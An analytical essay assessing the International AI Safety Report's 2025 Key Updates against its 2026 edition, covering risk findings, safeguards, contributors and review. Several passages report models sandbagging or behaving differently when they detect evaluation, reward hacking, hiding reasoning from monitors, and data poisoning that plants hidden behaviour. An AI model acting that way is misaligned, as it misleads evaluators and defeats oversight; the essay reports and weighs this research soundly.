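**Biological weapons.** On a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, current models did better than 94% of the experts who took it. The test is question-and-answer, so it measures the quality of advice, not whether someone could carry out the work. Much of the relevant information is already public, but Bengio and colleagues argue that models could still help both novices and experts by tailoring it to their specific problems.

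They also describe changes that could reduce the need for specialised skills. Some AI systems could already generate hypotheses and design experiments that had taken teams of experts weeks or months. Cloud laboratories, where customers run automated experiments remotely, could cut some research from months to hours. The number of AI tools made for biology was also growing. These advances also serve medicine, and AI systems had already helped validate new treatments.

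Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI's usefulness for weapons development limited and contested. Many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and AI's usefulness varied between stages of development. Experts disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker, and the safeguards that developers adopted as a precaution do not resolve that disagreement.

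**Cyber offence and defence.** The UK National Cyber Security Centre judged it almost certain (95% to 100% likely) that AI would make cyber offence more effective by 2027. AI was also helping defenders. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. Planted flaws may differ from those that programmers leave by accident.

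Bengio and colleagues do not predict whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A defender has to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. But an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each one. AI could help both sides by making it easier to search for flaws and to watch for intruders. In 2025, AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a whole attack alone, so the update treats human attackers using AI as the main near-term threat.

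Companies had already reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models, so Bengio and colleagues had evidence in this area from real use as well as from tests. METR's task set includes cybersecurity, and by May 2026 the strongest models were nearly too capable for it to measure. However, the set yields a single combined time horizon, which does not show how much of the progress was in cyber skills.

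**AI companions.** Some companion services reported tens of millions of active users. Bengio and colleagues say these services may help people with loneliness or depression, but they also cite reported cases of self-harm and concerns about emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs. They describe the risks as underexplored and likely to vary with the user and the software's design. The section doesn't estimate how often any of these harms occurs, so readers cannot weigh them against the benefits.

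**The labour market.** Several studies found no discernible effect of AI on total employment or average wages, but others found losses in particular groups. Employment may have been falling among young workers in occupations that use AI heavily, and it had fallen in some occupations where AI could do novices' tasks or substitute for skills such as translation. Both sets of findings can be true, because a national average can stay flat while a small group loses work. AI's poor results on realistic office tasks are one possible reason the overall effect was small.

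Bengio and colleagues also write that AI had raised productivity in law, customer service and software development. For software they cite two papers, but one is the study in which 16 experienced developers took longer with AI. They describe that result correctly in the section on capabilities, so citing it in the labour section is probably a mistake. The other paper, which reports workplace experiments with code completion, is therefore their only support in that section for a productivity gain in software.

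A few studies had shown that models can sometimes tell when researchers are evaluating them and then change their behaviour. In some cases, they gave outputs that could mislead evaluators about what the models can do, for instance by performing below their ability. Bengio and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, and they stress that the evidence comes mainly from laboratories and that its implications for everyday use are very uncertain. Other researchers had found that these abilities were not yet good enough to cause harm after release.

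This risk matters for the others because much of the evidence about them comes from tests. A model that hides what it can do will score too low on dangerous skills, and one that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Researchers hoped to catch such behaviour by reading the steps that reasoning models write out, but those steps do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

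Evaluators in 2026 also had to guard against models that pass a test without doing the task properly. METR searches its test runs for such "reward hacks" with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before METR publishes a time horizon.

### Safeguards in layers

In the second update, Bengio and colleagues describe developers' safeguards against these risks at three stages: training the model, building it into a product, and tracing its use after release. Using several layers of safeguards, known as defence-in-depth, can stop attacks that a single layer would miss. If each of three safeguards missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. The real protection is weaker than this because attackers can study the safeguards and design an attack for each layer. Researchers have shown that this works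 against some layered systems.

**Training.** Developers can remove harmful material from the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. This seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are so large that some harmful material is likely to remain. Filtering can also remove skills that customers want, since the same coding skills are useful for writing software and for attacking it.

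Developers can train a model that has dangerous knowledge to refuse to share it. In adversarial training, they write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Models trained this way became somewhat harder to attack during 2025, according to the developers' own figures, but sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they could make several attempts. Researchers had also shown that a small amount of malicious training data could plant unwanted behaviour in a model of any size. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that getting around safeguards may be taking fewer resources relative to building them.

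Training can also have unintended effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. A developer who tests only the skill that changed would miss this. Such effects make it hard to infer a modified model's safety from that of the original.

**Monitoring.** Once a model is in use, a developer can monitor the hardware, the user's requests, and the model's internal activity, written reasoning and final output. If something looks dangerous, the developer can block the response or call in a person. Bengio and colleagues report that these methods prevent many potential harms, but that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it and still produce the unwanted result. Written reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence when developers do not train the model on it.

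Agents are harder to supervise than chatbots because they act quickly and in many settings. Some developers now require a user to approve an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. This gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, but it also makes the agent slower and less useful.

Provenance tools help people find out where content came from. A watermark in text is a slight preference for certain words, which readers do not notice but a detector can recognise as a statistical pattern. Developers watermark images by subtly changing pixels, and audio by altering the sound wave. They can also attach a digital signature or a record of how a file was made. Some of these methods became more reliable in 2025, and one image method survived compression and some kinds of editing.

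People can still remove, forge or damage watermarks with fairly simple processing. A watermark can help show that a file came from AI, but a file without one may also have come from AI. Developers are working on similar tools for identifying models, including watermarks in the weights of open-weight models, and on digital identities for agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad tracking could also expose legitimate users to surveillance. They think it is too early to judge whether the systems for agents will work at scale.

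### Open-weight models and company frameworks

The leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, and the gap had been shrinking. Bengio and colleagues say these models benefit research, access and transparency, but also report that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Many of the safeguards above depend on the developer running the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave those safeguards out.

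Safeguards on a closed model also keep a capability out of circulation only until an open model reaches the same level, which may take less than a year. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge before release, but others reversed this with a small amount of further training. Filtering the training data appears more robust. Bengio and colleagues describe the technical protections for open-weight models as immature.

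By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks mostly address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. They typically describe tests and capability thresholds, how the company will secure its model weights, and when it might restrict or delay a release.

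The number of frameworks is weak evidence of how well they work. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. This is unfortunate because watermarks are fairly easy to remove and a company cannot take back stolen weights. Many frameworks also lack a clear link between a model's capabilities and the harm it might do, so readers often have to use a company's planned response to infer how much risk it accepts.

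Governments had also begun to set expectations. The second update lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, South Korea's Basic Act on AI and a reporting framework from the G7 and the OECD, among others. Most were from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether they would work.

Some developers have started to write safety cases, a practice from aviation and nuclear engineering. A safety case sets out a claim about how a system will behave, with the argument and evidence for it, so that others can look for weaknesses. Experts still disagree about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations in the G7 reporting scheme found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice. Bengio and colleagues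 could compare capability scores from one year to the next, but they conclude that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards is uncertain, partly because researchers have few shared measures for it.

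## Who wrote and reviewed them, and what country backing means

Much of the evidence in the two updates was new or contested, so readers have to rely on the people who selected and weighed it. Bengio and colleagues write in their Transformer article that the first update keeps the full report's "high standards, expert input, and backing of 30 countries". Whether that is true depends on what each group of contributors did and what "backing" means.

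Writers choose the evidence and draft the text. Advisers guide the writers and reviewers comment on a draft, but neither group decides the final wording. Endorsing a report means accepting its conclusions as one's own, and a person can advise on or review a report without endorsing it. Backing is the vaguest of these terms, since it can mean anything from paying for a report to agreeing with it.

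### Who is on the contributor pages

The table counts the people and organisations that Bengio and colleagues list in the front matter of each document.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other writers | 16 | 11 | 31 |
| All writers | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
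| International organisations on the panel | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Secretariat staff | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Outside experts thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | 71 |
| Civil society reviewers (organisations) | None listed | None listed | 30 |
| Industry reviewers (organisations) | None listed | None listed | 18 |

The totals for the updates include Privitera and Mindermann. The 2026 edition lists them separately, so they are not among its 33 writers.

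Eleven people worked on all three documents, including the two lead writers, Privitera and Mindermann, and seven people who became chapter leads or core writers of the 2026 edition. Seven others worked on the first update but not the second, including Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Nicole Wheeler of ARIA, a British research funding agency. The second update added Stephen Casper of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Casper later led the 2026 edition's section on technical safeguards, so the team seems to have picked its extra writers to suit the subject. All 20 people who wrote for either update also contributed to the 2026 edition, along with 15 new writers.

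The updates' smaller writing teams are no sign that the writers took less care, because each writer had much less to write. The full 2026 edition has almost seven pages and 44 references per writer, compared with fewer than two pages and nine references in the first update, and just over two pages and 13 references in the second.

Outside review shrank far more. Counting each organisation as one reviewer, the 2026 edition has 119 outside reviewers, or about one for every two pages. The first update has one for every six pages, and the second has one for every nine. The real gap may be larger, since an organisation can ask several of its staff to read a draft. All eight people thanked in the updates were also informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, so the updates drew on a small part of the same group of reviewers.

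Not all of the 119 were complete outsiders, however. Five of the 30 civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, each employed one of the writers. Clare is a sixth connection. Bengio and colleagues describe him as independent in the second update, but his biography in Transformer lists an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is already among the five because it employed Manning. In its 2024 rules, the UK government asked for transparency about contributors' interests, but for most contributors the front matter discloses only an employer.

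The publicity for the updates makes the group look larger than it was. The October press release carried by PR Newswire describes the report as "authored by a diverse group of over 100 independent experts", but that figure applies to the report as a whole. Only 18 people wrote the first update. Its front matter accounts for at most 80 people, counting one for every panel seat and the five outside commenters, or 94 with the Secretariat, whose staff are not really independent experts in this sense.

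The online listing for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) also uses "author" broadly. It lists 92 authors, including Bengio, which is exactly the total of the Chair, the 33 writers, the two advisers to the Chair, the 24 Senior Advisers and the 32 panel seats. The match suggests that the panel's members are among the authors, although their formal role is only to comment.

### How the 2026 edition's review worked

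Bengio and colleagues describe the review process near the start of the 2026 edition. Outside experts read early drafts. The team then combined the drafts and sent the text to the panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and made the changes they thought appropriate.

A week after publication, Clare and Casper gave more detail in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an interview for The AI Policy Podcast at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Clare said the team chose the informal reviewers for their expertise in particular topics and gave them specific sections to read. He thought hundreds of people had reviewed the document in total, but he did not know the exact number.

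Casper said the writers had to incorporate feedback from some of the report's formal leaders and advisers, but not from companies or governments. He recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph and could not get the writers to change it. This is good evidence that companies had no veto, at least in that case. It doesn't show how often the writers accepted companies' suggestions, and neither Casper nor Clare gave figures.

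According to Clare, the Secretariat is responsible only for delivering the report. The writers have contracts with Mila, the institute Bengio founded, not with the British government. This protects them from the government, but it also concentrates power in the Chair, who already chooses the writers and has the final say on the text. The panel is the only group in the process with members appointed by someone else, so comments from outside his team are valuable even when the writers can reject them.

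The UK government's 2024 rules, written for the two iterations of the first report, entitled panel members to see a near-final version before recording any objections. Bengio and colleagues do not mention this step in their account of the 2026 edition. That edition's table of contents has no section like the interim report's "Differing views", though a member's objection could still be in a footnote.

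### Which steps the updates went through

Neither update contains a comparable description of its review, so readers have to piece together the steps from other sources. Some outside experts clearly commented, because Bengio and colleagues thank five of them in the first update and three in the second. They do not say which passages these experts read or at what stage.

Both updates state that the panel also provided technical feedback. This statement alone would be weak evidence, since the 2026 edition uses the same wording and the team could have copied it from one document to the next. Some independent support comes from the German research centre DFKI, whose *First key update to the AI Safety Report* says the centre's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, contributed to the first update as the German government's appointee to the panel. DFKI doesn't specify how he contributed.

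There is less evidence about the Senior Advisers. The same 23 names appear in both updates. The University of Maryland College of Information's *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks* (2025) describes one of them, Lee Tiedrich, as a Senior Adviser to "the report and key updates", and says that contributors to the report wrote, advised on and reviewed the first update. Neither this source nor the updates' contributor pages show how much she or the other 22 advisers did.

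No public source appears to give the length of any of these steps. The dates of the evidence do limit how long the last stages can have taken:

- **First update:** It has results from August 2025 and came out on 15 October. The last additions to the text, any comments on them and the preparation for publication therefore took 75 days at most, and no more than 45 if the results date from the end of August.
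- **Second update:** One of its charts includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. Publication followed 57 days later.
- **2026 edition:** It covers evidence from before December 2025, and came out 64 days after the start of that month.

The final stages of the second update and the full edition could thus have taken about the same time, although the full edition has almost eight times as many pages. These times are upper limits on the gap between the newest evidence and publication. They don't cover earlier rounds of review, for which the full edition had more time.

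The schedule must also have been demanding for the reviewers. The writers were still adding material to the second update a little over two weeks before the first came out, so the panel may have had both drafts within a few weeks of each other. The combined draft of the 2026 edition followed soon afterwards or may have overlapped with the second update. Members with full-time jobs as government officials or professors had to fit in all three drafts. Some may have only skimmed the updates, though there is no record of how many replied or how long their comments were.

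### The Australian contributors

The Australian government's account of the review seems to conflict with the updates' front matter. The government's web page for the first update credits four Australian "civil society and industry contributors": the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the same four on its page for the second. Neither update lists any of them. If the Australian pages are right, the updates had outside review that Bengio and colleagues did not acknowledge.

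The department more likely took the names from the 2026 edition. That edition lists all four organisations as reviewers, three under civil society and Harmony Intelligence under industry. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) credits them in the same order. The department last revised all of these pages on 1 June 2026, almost four months after the full edition came out, and could easily have used one paragraph for all three documents. But for the 2025 edition, it leaves out Good Ancestors Policy and adds a temporary group of AI experts.

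The department's pages also contain at least one error. The page for the 2026 edition has a publication date of 3 February 2025, which is a year too early. Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu, may have privately asked the four organisations for comments on the updates, but that would make them sources for his advice rather than formal reviewers from industry and civil society. The updates' own lists are better evidence of who reviewed them, because the Secretariat that coordinated the work also helped produce the lists.

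### What "backed" means

In the October press release, Bengio's office uses "backed" in two ways. Near the top of the text carried by PR Newswire, it says that over 30 countries and international organisations back the report, and at the end it says that an Expert Advisory Panel of their nominees does. The second update's release, carried by AAP, repeats the claim about countries. The closing description in the release for the 2026 edition, also carried by AAP, makes the more modest claim about the panel.

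The difference matters because a nominee can support a text without committing a government to it, and many nominees had no power to commit one. About half of the 28 country nominees on the UK government's July 2025 list worked for a ministry or public agency. The others included university professors and the heads of research institutes. Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer, and Mexico had nominated the managing director of a company called LobsterTel. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone.

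Because of the disclaimers, a country's backing cannot be cited as evidence that it agrees with the findings, which would be the strongest sense of backing. Bengio and colleagues state in the first update that it "does not represent" the views of the Chair, any individual contributor, or any government that supported its development. Taken literally, this would mean that the update did not represent the views of Bengio, who wrote its foreword. In the second update, they changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which is probably what they had meant in October. The 2026 edition uses the same wording. Under either version, a government may still agree with everything in an update.

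The notice about the panel rules out only the endorsement of policies, and the reports recommend none. It does not establish whether the panel's members agreed with the scientific findings, and the updates contain no vote or signature showing whether they did.

Country backing establishes little, as the example of the United States shows. A nominee from its Department of Commerce was on the July 2025 list, and the country must still have belonged to the panel that autumn for the updates to have had representatives from 30 countries. By February 2026 it was no longer on the panel, leaving 29. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it did elsewhere at the time.

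The word "sign" is surprising here because the 2024 rules have no signing step. But if a country can take its name off a full edition, leaving it on is a mild form of support. There is no evidence that Bengio's team offered governments the same choice for the updates. One of the 30 countries backing the October update declined to put its name to the next full edition less than four months later.

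"Over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct for both the updates and the 2026 edition as a combined total, which was 33 in autumn 2025 and 32 in February 2026, but it would be wrong to read it as more than 30 countries. Bengio gives the more exact figure of 29 nations in the abstract of the 2026 edition.

Country backing means support for the series, not for the text of either update. This support is useful because a national nominee gives ministries a reason to read the updates and someone to ask about them. For example, Germany's research centre and the Australian government both publicised the first update.

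The 2026 edition also has forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, whereas the updates have only Bengio's. The ministers' forewords are a visible sign of political support, though they don't bind either government to every finding. For the updates, "experts nominated by 30 countries had the chance to comment" would have been accurate. "Backing of 30 countries" is defensible if it refers to the series, but many readers will take it to mean that 30 governments agree.

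### Can an update have the standing of a full edition?

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl clearly think that the first update maintains the report's standards, but they do not explain in the article why a shorter process should be enough. Their position seems to need an argument like this:

1. A full edition owes its standing to its contributors and its process, and not to its length.
2. The updates had essentially the same contributors and process.
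3. A short text on a few subjects needs fewer reviewers than a long text on many.
4. An update therefore deserves as much trust as a full edition on the subjects it covers.

A report's standing can mean its scientific reliability or its acceptance by governments and other groups, and the two have different requirements. A 28-page text can be more accurate than a 220-page one. But the Carnegie Endowment (2024), drawing on a meeting of experts it held with researchers at Oxford, argues that global political support depends on including a broad range of stakeholders, and that including more of them makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. If that is right, an update can be as reliable as a full edition and still carry less weight with those who had no part in it.

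The panel arguably provides the necessary breadth of governments, since its members come from every inhabited continent and the same countries took part in the updates. The case is weaker for civil society organisations and companies, which had a formal role in the 2026 edition but no visible one in the updates.

The claim that the contributors were the same is well supported for the writers and advisers. All of the updates' writers went on to work on the full edition, which added only one new Senior Adviser, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. The claim about the process is much weaker. The number of named outside experts fell from 71 to five in one update and three in the other, the lists no longer included industry and civil society reviewers, and nobody has published an account of the steps that replaced them. Bengio and colleagues may have run a careful internal review, but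 readers cannot check this. The 2024 rules said that the process should be "open and publicly known", and a paragraph in each update would have been enough to meet that standard.

The Key Updates got less review per page than a full edition but may have needed more, so their short length may not justify having fewer reviewers. They rely on very recent studies, which other researchers have had little time to criticise or repeat. Shortening a complicated result can also remove the qualification that made it accurate. And choosing what to include in a selective report is a judgement that outsiders might dispute.

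Another careful reader might have caught the two citation errors described earlier, one in each update. But the 2026 edition has more than eight times as many references as either update and very likely contains errors too. Determining whether the lighter review made the updates less accurate would require a count of errors per page in all three documents.

The absence of company reviewers could even be an advantage. The second update discusses the safety frameworks of 12 companies, eight of which later reviewed the 2026 edition. Leaving them out of the update's review meant they could not use it to soften passages about themselves. But those companies also know their own frameworks best and could have corrected factual mistakes. The main drawback of asking them for corrections would have been the extra time. The team could still have kept control of the text, since the full edition's writers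 were free to reject companies' comments, as Casper's example shows.

Saving time is the best reason for a lighter review. An update that went through every step of the full process might have come out no earlier than the next full edition, which would have made it pointless. This is a strong reason to issue the updates as they were, but it doesn't show that they had the same standing as the full report, because they gave up some scrutiny to provide information earlier.

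The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests another way to balance speed against review. The panel's working groups would publish reports twice a year, with extra ones on urgent topics. Each report would appear as a preliminary draft as soon as its working group approved it, and would become final only after consultation with a broader committee of experts.

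Officials may hesitate to act on an update labelled as a draft, and may find it hard to cite because it could change. A ten-week consultation on the second update would also have been impractical for Bengio and his team, because it would have ended just as the 2026 edition came out. In effect, that edition served as the consultation. It covered the same subjects again with 15 additional writers, and 48 organisations had the chance to comment. The updates were provisional in much the same way as the Oxford proposal's drafts, but were not labelled as such.

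## How the findings held up

A finding in a Key Update may still be right, may be out of date because of later events, such as a new model beating a score that was accurate in 2025, or may have been wrong or weakly supported when it was published. Only findings of the last kind count against the updates' lighter review, because no reviewer in September 2025 could have known what a model released in 2026 would do.

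Newer models have surpassed most of the test scores in the first update. This does little to undermine the update, because Bengio and his colleagues usually dated their figures. For example, the best models did answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly in August 2025. The full edition of February 2026 is the obvious place to look for claims that were weak from the start, since much the same team covered the same subjects in it.

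Agreement between the updates and the full edition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents share writers and some sources, so an error could easily pass from one to the next. A change is more informative because it means the writers reconsidered.

### What the 2026 edition kept and changed

| Subject | Key Updates | 2026 edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gains | New training techniques, as opposed to larger models | Increasingly post-training, though larger training runs still help | Revised |
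| Mathematics | Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | The same | Kept |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 26% correct | Absent from the chapter on capabilities | Dropped there |
| Biological weapons | Developers could not rule out that models would help novices | The same | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; unclear whether attack or defence gains more | The same, with more evidence of real use | Kept |
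| Jobs | Little overall effect, possible losses among young workers | The same | Kept |
| AI companions | Tens of millions of users, risks underexplored | Tens of millions of users, a small share of them lonelier and less sociable | Revised |
| Models that recognise tests | A small number of laboratory studies | "More common" since January 2025 | Revised |
| Safeguards | Attacks harder, but skilled attackers often succeed | Attacks harder, but rephrasing or splitting a request can still work | Kept |
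| Company frameworks | At least 12 companies | 12 companies | Kept |

The first row is the closest thing to a retraction in the February edition, where Bengio and colleagues write that more computing power for initial training also continues to improve models. The October update included this qualification in its main text but not in its summary of key points.

The other two revisions reflect new evidence. The edition begins to say how common harm from AI companions is, which the update did not attempt. It also adds to the finding on models that recognise tests, reporting that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and warning that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This is firmer than the update's statement, but it does not suggest that the update was wrong to be cautious four months earlier.

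In one case the update is more accurate than the edition. It makes clear that an AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in software for DARPA's competition. The edition had a fuller review, but its executive summary says an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The flaws were in real software, but most readers will assume programmers had left them there by accident.

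The edition measures change against January 2025 throughout, and its introduction does not mention the Key Updates, so readers have to make all these comparisons themselves. Someone who had relied on the October update would not learn from the new edition which of the update's findings the writers had since reconsidered.

### Two hours or half an hour?

The most confusing difference concerns the length of task that AI can complete. The October 2025 update put it at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The February 2026 edition said in its list of key developments that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes. A reader who saw only these two statements might wrongly conclude that the length had fallen by three-quarters between October and February.

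The explanation is the success rate. The update uses the 50% time horizon, and the edition's headline uses an 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes four times out of five. Both are points on the curve given earlier, with h as the 50% horizon and b as its steepness. For a success rate of 80% on tasks of length t, (t / h)^b must equal one quarter, so

t = h / 4^(1/b)

With b equal to 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. In practice, success falls off more gently as tasks get longer, so a developer who wants 80% success has to accept even shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons. In a passage on the limitations of the best systems, the edition gives horizons of just over two hours at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a b of about 0.8.

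The same rule explains the edition's starting point. The table uses METR's original 50% estimates, as reproduced on the course web page *AI Doubling Rate*. For the two older models, the 80% estimates are between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 minutes | 7 to 10 minutes |
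| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | About 25 minutes |

The figure "under 10 minutes a year ago" fits o1, and "about half an hour" fits GPT-5 or a slightly better successor. The two documents are therefore consistent on what AI could do and how fast it was improving. METR's paper found almost the same doubling time at an 80% success rate (204 days) as at 50% (207 days).

The table also suggests why the update and the article announcing it start from different figures. In the article, published in Transformer, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the horizon had risen from about 40 minutes in January 2025, whereas the update gives a starting point of 18 minutes "over the past year". Neither text names its starting model, but 40 minutes matches o1, the best model in METR's data in January 2025, and 18 minutes matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best in August 2024. The choice of starting point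 makes no real difference to the doubling time.

The update's figure of "over 2 hours" has also held up under changes to the measurement. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281. In January 2026, METR re-estimated it on a larger set of tasks and got 214 minutes (METR, 2026). METR then found a mistake in its statistical model, in the step that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme, and fixing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Even a 20% cut would leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes on the new tasks.

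Neither document makes clear who would take two hours to do these tasks. METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the task. When it compared them with people who maintained the code, on a handful of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A "two-hour task" in the update therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but may take someone who knows the project only a few minutes.

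The edition's choice of an 80% success rate is an improvement for anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system. But "reliably" overstates the performance of a system that fails one time in five, and the edition says elsewhere that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. The rise in task length from under 10 minutes to half an hour is also almost entirely within the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a modest gain in ability can produce a large jump. The rise from 40 minutes to over two hours, which the edition's headline omits, is better evidence of progress.

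The edition also states that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks fall below 25% on four-hour tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It reports an 80% success rate on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and a curve through that point and the 50% point gives about 40% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a few long tasks, but the edition doesn't explain it.

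The edition's 50% time horizon figure was already out of date when it was published. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, and in December it estimated almost five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### Three contested studies

Comparing the updates with the 2026 edition is a better test of their conclusions than of the evidence behind them. Three studies cited in the first update were already controversial when it came out, and all three concern how well AI works outside easy tests.

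The update states that only 5% of task-specific generative AI systems, and 40% of general-purpose language models, "are successfully integrated into real-world production". Its source is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at MIT NANDA, a project on networks of AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed over 300 publicly announced AI projects.

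The percentages in that study are shares of organisations. About 60% had evaluated task-specific tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. The update presents the 5% as a success rate for AI systems, which is a different quantity. Among organisations that reached a pilot, one in four went on to production, a much higher rate than the one in 20 among all organisations.

Critics also objected that the sample was small and that success depended largely on what interviewees said about productivity or profit, without company accounts to back it up. The study recommended agents that learn and remember, which is close to what NANDA itself was working on. Bengio and his colleagues mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, but this study has none because it came from a university project. They cite version 0.1 and mention none of these limits, although they give the sample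 size of the developer trial on the previous page.

The fieldwork covered only the first half of 2025, so the study cannot show whether stalled pilots later became products, and it is unclear whether anyone has followed up the same organisations. The 2026 edition's opening chapter, on capabilities and adoption, does not repeat the figure and says more cautiously that many enterprises are struggling to adopt AI successfully. The study's finding was weakly supported when published, and the update also misdescribed it. A reviewer who knew the business literature would probably have objected. The surrounding argument still holds without the finding, because the update's evidence of poor performance on workplace tasks comes mainly from simulations of office and customer service work.

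**The 19% slowdown** comes from a trial with a much stronger design. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's early-2025 models. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved about 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

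Random assignment makes it unlikely that the result came from developers saving their hardest tasks for AI. The main criticism is that the result may not apply widely, because the trial had only sixteen developers, most had little practice with Cursor, and few programmers know their code as well as these did. METR's earlier comparison of maintainers with contractors also suggests that familiarity matters, since an AI assistant can save very little time on a bug that a maintainer can fix in five minutes. All four researchers who ran the trial had also worked on the time-horizon paper, so the same group produced both one of the most encouraging measurements in the update and one of the most discouraging.

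METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, after the new edition was out. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Some developers had also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR concluded that it needed a different study design. The original result still holds for the tools of early 2025, but it is probably out of date for later ones.

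The 2026 edition kept the finding but explained it less well. The update gives the number of developers and suggests why familiarity with the code might have mattered. The edition reports only that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed they were working faster. It also cites the trial as one of five references for productivity gains in customer service, consulting and writing. The update had cited the same trial as evidence of higher productivity in software, so the most likely explanation is that the edition's much larger group of reviewers missed a similar mistake, although the trial may have been included because the sentence also says that effects vary.

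The third study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not used up the length allowed. The update's statement that reasoning models fail above a certain level of complexity comes from this study.

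Two objections appeared within weeks, notably in Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The first is that the test penalised length. A tower of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a model that has to write out every move may reach its output limit even if it has the right method. The second, more damaging objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In another puzzle, pairs of characters have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The researchers included such cases and counted the models' failure to solve them as a failure of reasoning.

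Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the two puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable cases. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Eight disks require only 255 moves, so length alone cannot explain the failures. Some of the original finding therefore holds, but it does not establish a general limit on complexity.

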